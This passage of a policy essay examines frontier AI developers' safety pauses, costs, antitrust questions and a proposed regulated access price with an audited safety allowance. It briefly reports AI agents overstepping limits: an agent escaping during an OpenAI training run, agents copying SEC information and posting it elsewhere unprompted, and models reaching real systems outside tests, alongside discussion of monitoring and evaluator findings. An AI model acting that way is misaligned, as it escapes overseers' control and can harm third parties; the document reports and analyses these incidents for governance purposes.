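OpenAI had partly committed itself to the August slowdown in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to slow work on a model like Astra until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The slowdown is good evidence that a written rule can restrain a developer even when following it is expensive. It is weaker evidence about the role of profits, because the rule would have applied whether or not OpenAI was making money.

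The September incident tested the new precautions. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August it had told its teams to pause any activity that set off the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was such an alert, the teams far exceeded that limit. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, although someone still has to decide to give the order.

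OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI planned to start again with more alignment training, even though the abandoned run had already penalised such escapes.

In November OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI also wants developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Unlike Britain's train operators, OpenAI mostly judges its own safety cases.

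### What the caution cost

OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a trivial amount for OpenAI.

The idle compute was worth more. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. About half of its compute went to serving users in 2025. If the share was similar in 2026, research and training used roughly $1 billion of compute every two weeks, and the August pause stopped only part of that work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the newly secured systems first, so safety's share of its research probably rose for a while.

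A developer that pauses also loses some of its lead. The August and September pauses together lasted about 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time, its odds against each rival would have fallen by about 6 per cent under the assumptions of Gan's main scenario. The true loss was smaller because a lot of work continued. OpenAI made a real sacrifice, but a company could make one of this size without dominating its market.

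Monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for monitored inference (running a model, whether for a customer or as part of training). If monitored inference took up 30 per cent of a developer's compute, the monitoring would need another 6 per cent, slightly more than the share Gan assumed for all safety work. OpenAI's estimate is one of the few public figures for safety spending at a leading developer, and it covers only one kind of precaution.

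Anthropic has spent staff time on safety, including time that engineers would otherwise have spent building products to sell. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test because someone had set up the isolation wrongly. 北京商报 reports that it then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training.

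### Profit, fear or politics?

OpenAI was losing money when it paused. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Google and Meta earn far more than either, yet the best-known pauses are OpenAI's. If profits were the main source of caution, one would expect the best-known pauses to be Google's and Meta's.

Fear of another accident better explains the timing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every major developer had reported a recent security incident by August, and OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or offering them first to selected partners. Axios added that "neither is stopping". OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that it had made them more urgent.

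Politics also had some influence. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, it wanted to approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI announced its September pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. President Trump, however, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a developer that wanted to please the White House had little reason to pause.

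Nobody can separate these causes from the available evidence. No frontier developer is under an access obligation, so there is no comparison group like the one the unsold reactors provided. Developers also disclose too little about their safety spending for anyone to check whether it rises and falls with their profits.

The pauses support a weaker form of the argument. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid interface kept running throughout the September pause, so the company still had income while work on its newest models was paused. A start-up with nothing to sell until its first model was ready would find a pause much harder to survive. A low cap on the access price would reduce OpenAI's income. A duty to serve would not have prevented the pause, because OpenAI stopped training and testing models but did not withdraw anything from customers.

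### Promises that a developer can rewrite

Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) notes that it weakened that promise in February 2026. Anthropic became profitable that same year. OpenAI's promise was still in force in August and slowed its work on Astra.

Anthropic's change can reasonably be defended, because in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves little unless its rivals slow down too. But anyone who defends it this way can't also claim that market power makes developers careful, because the defense implies that even the developer that was ahead didn't have enough protection from its profits to promise a pause by itself.

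In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Both safety researchers and people who want faster AI progress signed, so they presumably agreed about Anthropic's inconsistency more than about what it should have done. The number of signatures is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety.

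Investors are another source of pressure. Axios cites a report that some of Anthropic's backers wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and will soon have many more owners to satisfy. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay the share sale.

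### Evaluators with access but no powers

Developers have let outsiders examine them more closely than most companies would. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 to assess the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had not withheld anything that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR (2026) also reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

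In October Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other evaluators. These agreements let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has published unwelcome findings. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". From examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than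 outsiders would suppose.

METR's review is more informative than any announcement by a developer, because METR could look at what the safety spending had achieved. Its findings could mean that Anthropic spent too little, or that it spent generously on a problem nobody yet knows how to solve. Larger profits would help in the first case only if Anthropic chose to spend them on safety, and they might do little in the second.

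Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Amodei had made a similar comparison in September, and Karpf objected that bank examiners are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can embarrass a developer but cannot fine it or stop a training run. The electricity industry's reliability council had similarly limited powers before the 2003 blackout.

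### Slowing down together

Developers and their staff increasingly say that they need help to slow down. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and proposing a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of his largest competitors, responded favourably.

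Amodei wrote that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make serious harm from AI more likely. OpenAI has since argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause had hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Although these statements are convenient for companies that want the government to restrain their rivals, they count against the view that a leading developer's profits let it set its own pace.

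Competitors who agree to produce less, or to produce it later, may be breaking antitrust law, so the developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticize the request, calling it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership.

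A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it also bound their followers. Goldstein and Salib put the developers of open-weight models about six months behind. If only the leaders stopped for six months, their followers would catch up and the leaders would lose most of their advantage. If the agreement also held back the followers, the leaders would keep their six-month lead and could go on charging for it. An exemption limited to the most capable models would therefore be easier to trust than a broad one, especially if it did not cover prices, customers or the release of ordinary products.

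A narrow agreement might not need an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked several contributors about this and suggested, as one possible answer, that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation. The Justice Department could also give the companies an advance opinion, as Singh suggested for Project Glasswing. An exemption would give the developers more certainty, but it would leave the public less protected if the talks moved from training speed to prices.

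Nobody has settled what the companies would agree to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports choosing the speed of development deliberately but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. The White House Accord of September 2026 set no limit on speed. Amodei's second essay, which Parekh (2026) describes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, makes a more specific proposal, a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build the next AI. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, but it can abandon that version whenever it likes, as it could the promise it weakened in February.

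Concentration may help more with an agreement of this kind than with paying for safety. Five developers can negotiate more easily than 20, and each can notice sooner if another speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh found that such quick detection is essential for keeping a slower pace. Because this advantage comes from the small number of companies, it would remain even if their profits fell. A horizontal break-up would weaken it by adding companies to the talks, while an access obligation could leave the number of developers unchanged.

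## Which terms of a remedy would protect safety spending?

An access obligation need not add developers to the race, but a badly set price could still remove the money and the motive for safety work. Utility regulators face a similar problem. A company whose price is capped can still raise its profit by cutting quality, for example by employing fewer repair crews. Brown and Sappington (2023), who study electricity regulation, note that competition compels suppliers in many industries to offer high quality. A local electricity network has no competitors, so a regulator has to compel it to maintain quality.

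### How utility regulators protect quality

The traditional method lets a utility pass its costs on to customers. Each year it may collect

*O* + *D* + *rB*,

where *O* is its running costs, *D* is the year's depreciation, *B* is the regulated asset base (the value of equipment that customers have not yet paid off) and *r* is the permitted return. A utility that skips $10 million of maintenance must sooner or later lower its prices by $10 million, so it gains little by skimping. It also gains little by becoming more efficient, and if *r* is higher than investors require, it profits from building more than customers need. American states have been moving to other methods, but Joskow and Schmalensee (2024) write that this one remains an important complement to them.

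The main alternative is a price cap. In the usual formula, given in lecture notes by the economist Schrimpf, next year's price is this year's multiplied by (1 + *RPI* − *x*), where *RPI* is inflation and *x* is the efficiency gain the regulator expects. In the notes' British example, the regulator resets the cap for running costs every five years. Between resets, the company keeps whatever it saves, whether by working more efficiently or by cutting maintenance such as tree trimming.

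Regulators therefore often put a price on quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility with a million customers could save $10 million a year by trimming fewer trees near its power lines, but each customer would then lose power for 20 more minutes a year. A penalty of 75 cents per customer per minute would cost the utility $15 million, so it would keep trimming. A minimum standard, by contrast, forbids service below some level but gives the utility no reason to exceed it. *Acting on Performance-Based Regulation* (2013) reports that many American plans include standards for reliability, customer service and employees' safety, often with financial incentives.

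The best-known test of these standards is *Incentive regulation, service quality, and standards in U.S. electricity distribution* (Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka, 2010), which followed 78 large American utilities from 1993 to 1999. Some utilities were under price caps or similar schemes that let them keep their savings, and only some of those schemes had quality standards. The study measured reliability by the number of interruptions an average customer suffered in a year and the total time that customer spent without power.

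Utilities that could keep their savings left customers without power for longer, but did not clearly have more interruptions. This may be because a company can cut repair crews within months, whereas neglected equipment takes years to fail. Seven years may have been too short to see any resulting rise in interruptions. Where the scheme included quality standards, the standards offset the increase in outage length. However, the states chose their own rules, so the utilities with standards may have differed in other ways from those without.

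*Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009) reports that reliability declined in Ontario, Canada, over ten years of incentive regulation. This evidence covers a longer period but is much weaker, because a decline in one province could have had other causes.

A developer under a tight price cap could quickly cut the staff who respond when a monitoring system raises an alarm, and customers would not notice. But a regulator can measure some of this work, and could penalise a developer for each hour it takes to stop a training run after a serious alert, or for each class of agent whose logs nobody reads. The regulator should be wary of penalising reported incidents, because developers would then report fewer of them.

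### An access price with a safety allowance

These methods suggest an access price with four parts. In an invented example, a developer spends $3 billion training a model, including an ordinary return for its investors. The model will process 1 quadrillion tokens before a better one replaces it. Three in four models succeed commercially and the rest earn nothing, so a successful model has to earn $4 billion above its other costs to make up for the failures, as in the calculation for a risky telephone network. The developer's safety programme costs $500 million over the same period.

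| Part of the price | Total cost | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $2 billion | $2.00 |
| Share of training cost | $3 billion | $3.00 |
| Return for the risk of failure | $1 billion | $1.00 |
| Audited safety allowance | $500 million | $0.50 |
| **Access price** | **$6.5 billion** | **$6.50** |

The developer has to charge its own applications in its accounts at the same rates as outside customers. If those applications account for 40 per cent of use, outside customers pay 60 per cent of each cost item. Otherwise rivals would pay for the whole model, including the developer's own use of it. The allowance should cover the whole safety programme, including work on models the developer decides not to release, since it would otherwise lose money on safety work whenever a bad result led it to withhold a model.

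A safety allowance written into the price as a fixed sum would do nothing, because the developer could collect the 50 cents and spend it on something else. The regulator has to repay only what the developer actually spends. If customers repay a fraction *a* of each dollar, the developer in the safety-spending model keeps going until

−*p*′(*s*)·*b*·*H* = 1 − *a*.

In the earlier example, $100 million of extra testing would save the developer itself only $50 million. If outside customers repay $60 million, the testing costs the developer $40 million and is worth doing. But if outsiders account for only 40 per cent of use, they repay $40 million, leaving the developer to pay $60 million, and it again prefers to skip the testing. An allowance therefore gives the weakest incentive to a developer that mostly sells its own applications, and such a developer would still need a minimum standard.

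### How a developer could inflate the allowance

Pass-through gives the developer a reason to overstate its costs, and compute is easy to misprice. Suppose the safety team uses chips that would cost $250 million at a cloud company's advertised rate, but the developer gets a 56 per cent discount and pays $110 million. If it claims the advertised rate, it adds $140 million to the allowance, and outside customers pay $84 million of that.

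Relabelling is harder to catch. Suppose the regulator fixes the training part of the price in advance at $3 billion, to encourage efficiency, but lets the developer recover whatever it spends on safety. The developer then reports $500 million of ordinary training as alignment. It still collects the full $3 billion for training, the safety allowance doubles to $1 billion, and the access price rises to $7.00. Outside customers pay $300 million more for the same model, and the accounts show twice the safety spending even though the developer has done no extra safety work.

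An auditor could not simply call it fraud to relabel training as safety spending, because some training improves both safety and sales. British energy regulators had a similar difficulty when they treated running costs and investment differently, which gave companies a reason to prefer whichever earned them more. They later began regulating the two together. Regulating training and safety spending together would remove the reason to relabel, but also the special reward for safety.

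A better rule would limit the allowance to work that has little commercial use. Reasonable candidates are outside evaluations, security for the model weights, near-miss investigations and monitoring of internal agents. Anything that also makes the model more attractive to buyers would count as training. This would exclude some valuable alignment research, which a regulator could pay for through grants.

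The auditor would also need good records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an accounting writer argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. The same chip can run a safety experiment and a capability experiment on the same day, and without such records nobody could tell a year later which was which. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to create a federal regulator for frontier AI, defines a single spending figure that combines development, training, security and evaluation. The bill uses this figure to decide which companies are large, and it is adequate for that, but a regulator could not use it to calculate a safety allowance.

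### Using safety cases to decide what counts

A safety case could give the auditor a more principled test. The developer would have to state a claim, such as that the model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, and give the argument and evidence for it. The cost of a piece of work would qualify for the allowance if an outside reviewer had accepted the case and removing that work would leave a gap in it. A developer that claimed $500 million of general training as safety work would have to show which part of the argument depended on it.

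In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues group the arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from doing so, that it would behave well even where it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is usually the cheapest to support, because the developer only has to show that the model fails certain tests. METR thought Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly for this reason. As models become more capable, they stop failing those tests, and the developer has to rely on monitoring or on evidence about the model's aims, both of which cost more. If a regulator fixed the allowance for five years, as in a British price cap, it would probably be too low once the developer needed this more expensive evidence.

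The method is limited because nobody can yet write a convincing case that a highly capable model will behave well, so a reviewer may have to reject every case or accept a weak one. If the reviewer rejected them all, at least no access duty would apply to the model. The reviewer should come from outside the company, since a developer that judges its own case could approve whatever it wants to charge for.

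### Certified customers and delayed access

An access obligation could be limited to customers with a certificate, much as the telephone registration programme covered only equipment that had passed. The developer would have fewer strangers to vet and less reason to fear harm from them, and it could still refuse anyone without a certificate. But certificates favour large firms. A $50,000 certificate would take 5 per cent of the budget of a start-up with $1 million to spend, but a negligible share of a bank's. It therefore makes sense to require one only for riskier kinds of access, such as fine-tuning or a model with fewer safeguards. The FRONTIER Act similarly lists a new fine-tuning capability and the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment.

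Delaying rivals' access to the newest model would give the developer some months to earn back its investment and to find faults while it still knew all its customers. However, if imitators catch up in about six months, rivals could already get a similar model elsewhere by the time a six-month delay ended. Delay also preserves the reward for being first while the access price reduces earnings from older models, and in Gan's model that combination makes developers race harder.

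A delay before rivals get access would work better if it ended when a reviewer accepted the model's safety case, rather than on a fixed date. The developer's own applications would have to wait too, so that finishing the safety work became the fastest way to start earning money. Otherwise, the developer could drag out its safety case to keep rivals away while selling products built on the same model. The developer could still use the model internally during the delay, including for research on the next model, so internal use would need a separate safety review.

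### When the obligation should end

A fixed end date gives investors some assurance that the government will not regulate a successful model forever. Telephone regulators struggled to make such promises credible. An end date for each model, say 18 months after release, would be easier for the government to keep than one for the whole law, because customers could move to the next model instead of losing the service.

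An end date would also help with safety. A developer that must go on serving an old model must also keep monitoring it and repairing its safeguards against new jailbreaks, even after the staff who know it best have moved on. The end date should let the developer retire the model, but the safety duties should continue if the developer chooses to keep selling it, because the model is just as dangerous after the obligation lapses.

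### Safety duties for downstream firms

A remedy can attach duties to the right of access and require any firm that resells the service to impose the same duties on its customers. International telephone signalling went wrong partly because nobody passed duties on in this way. The duties should depend on what the firm can control.

| What the firm may do | Its duties | What remains with the developer |
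|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Check who its customers are, keep logs and report incidents | Repairing the model and watching for misuse |
| Fine-tune the model | The same, and test the adapted model before release | Limiting dangerous fine-tuning and monitoring the result |
| Hold the weights | The same, and protect the weights and monitor every use | Disclosing known faults and offering repairs |

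These duties must supplement the developer's own, or they could backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues describe, especially under a regulated price. A regulator could reduce that risk by cutting the safety allowance whenever the developer passes a task to its customers.

### Who would be responsible for the whole system?

A cloud company, a developer and its downstream firms could all fail to deal with a hazard that involves more than one of them, as happened among companies on Britain's railways and before the Ohio blackout. For instance, the cloud company might notice an unusual transfer of data while the developer saw a strange series of queries, and neither would know that both were part of the same theft. One body should therefore receive incident reports from all three groups and have the power to order any of them to act.

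The safety regulator need not set prices, but it has to be able to overrule whoever does. Suppose it orders a developer to monitor all its internal agents, and a separate price regulator, under pressure from customers, refuses to count the expense when setting prices. The developer would have to obey the order and pay for it out of the return that the price regulator had promised its investors. The simplest solution is to let the safety regulator certify an allowance for safety spending that the price regulator must include in the price.

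### What the bills in Congress would do

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would each create such a safety regulator within the Commerce Department. None of the bills' published terms would limit what a developer may charge or give customers a right to use a model.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July and sent to committee; since revised | Published safety plans, audits and licensed outside verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards |
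| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Government approval before a developer may release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability for harm to third parties |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would let the government block a dangerous model. They consider the SAFE AI draft the strongest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which would slow the race directly, whereas a safety allowance only pays for precautions. But most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, when today's models would be long out of date.

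LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version, which was still in committee in September. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that version, has not joined the revised one, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff has announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking experts for comments when they published their outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, so all three groups of sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

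The July FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these texts, and it contains several provisions that an access regulator would need. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to give a licensed verifier their unredacted records at any time. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Other large developers would undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Each violation could cost $1 million a day.

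Some of the bill's terms would need changing if Congress added a duty to serve. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full finding. An access law would have to excuse the developer from serving customers during a suspension. The bill also treats a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Compulsory access would give more people the benefits, so a model could pass this test with weaker precautions. A separate limit on catastrophic risk would prevent this.

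Developers may have to hire external safety auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to do so. These auditors could help check a safety allowance, though the requirement would not itself create one.

### Could a regulator know enough?

The strongest practical objection to all this is that a regulator would be setting terms for an industry it doesn't understand. Goldstein and Salib oppose price regulation partly for this reason. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that favours independent verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves too fast for any law to keep up.

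In the worked example, the regulator assumed that three models in four succeed. If only three in five do, a successful model must bring in $5 billion rather than $4 billion, and the fair price is $7.50. Keeping the price at $6.50 would leave the developer $1 billion short on each success, twice the safety allowance. Managers looking for savings would then have a reason to cut safety staff, who bring in no sales.

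But safety rules without access duties require much of the same knowledge. A safety regulator must find out what a developer spends on security, how its customers use the model, how its staff use it internally and whether the precautions work, and an auditor would base the allowance on those same facts. To keep this knowledge from becoming outdated, the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the verifier would lose its licence if they became obsolete. Freedman's own solution is to have competing verifiers who are accountable for results, and he praised the bill for moving in that direction.

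The reply works for the safety allowance but not for the whole price. A safety regulator does not need to know how often models fail commercially or how many tokens customers will buy, and estimates of those numbers caused the problem in the example. British regulators rely less on such estimates by offering companies a menu. A company that accepts a smaller allowance for investment gets a stronger incentive to save and a higher expected return, so regulators learn something about its true costs from its choice. A similar menu for AI developers would have to exclude safety costs, or a developer could earn the higher return by promising to do less safety work.

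Under a nondiscrimination rule, the developer would set its own prices and could charge more for a safer model. The regulator would compare what similar customers pay rather than set the price, so it would avoid the hardest estimates, such as how many of the developer's models will fail. It would still have to judge claims about capacity and security.
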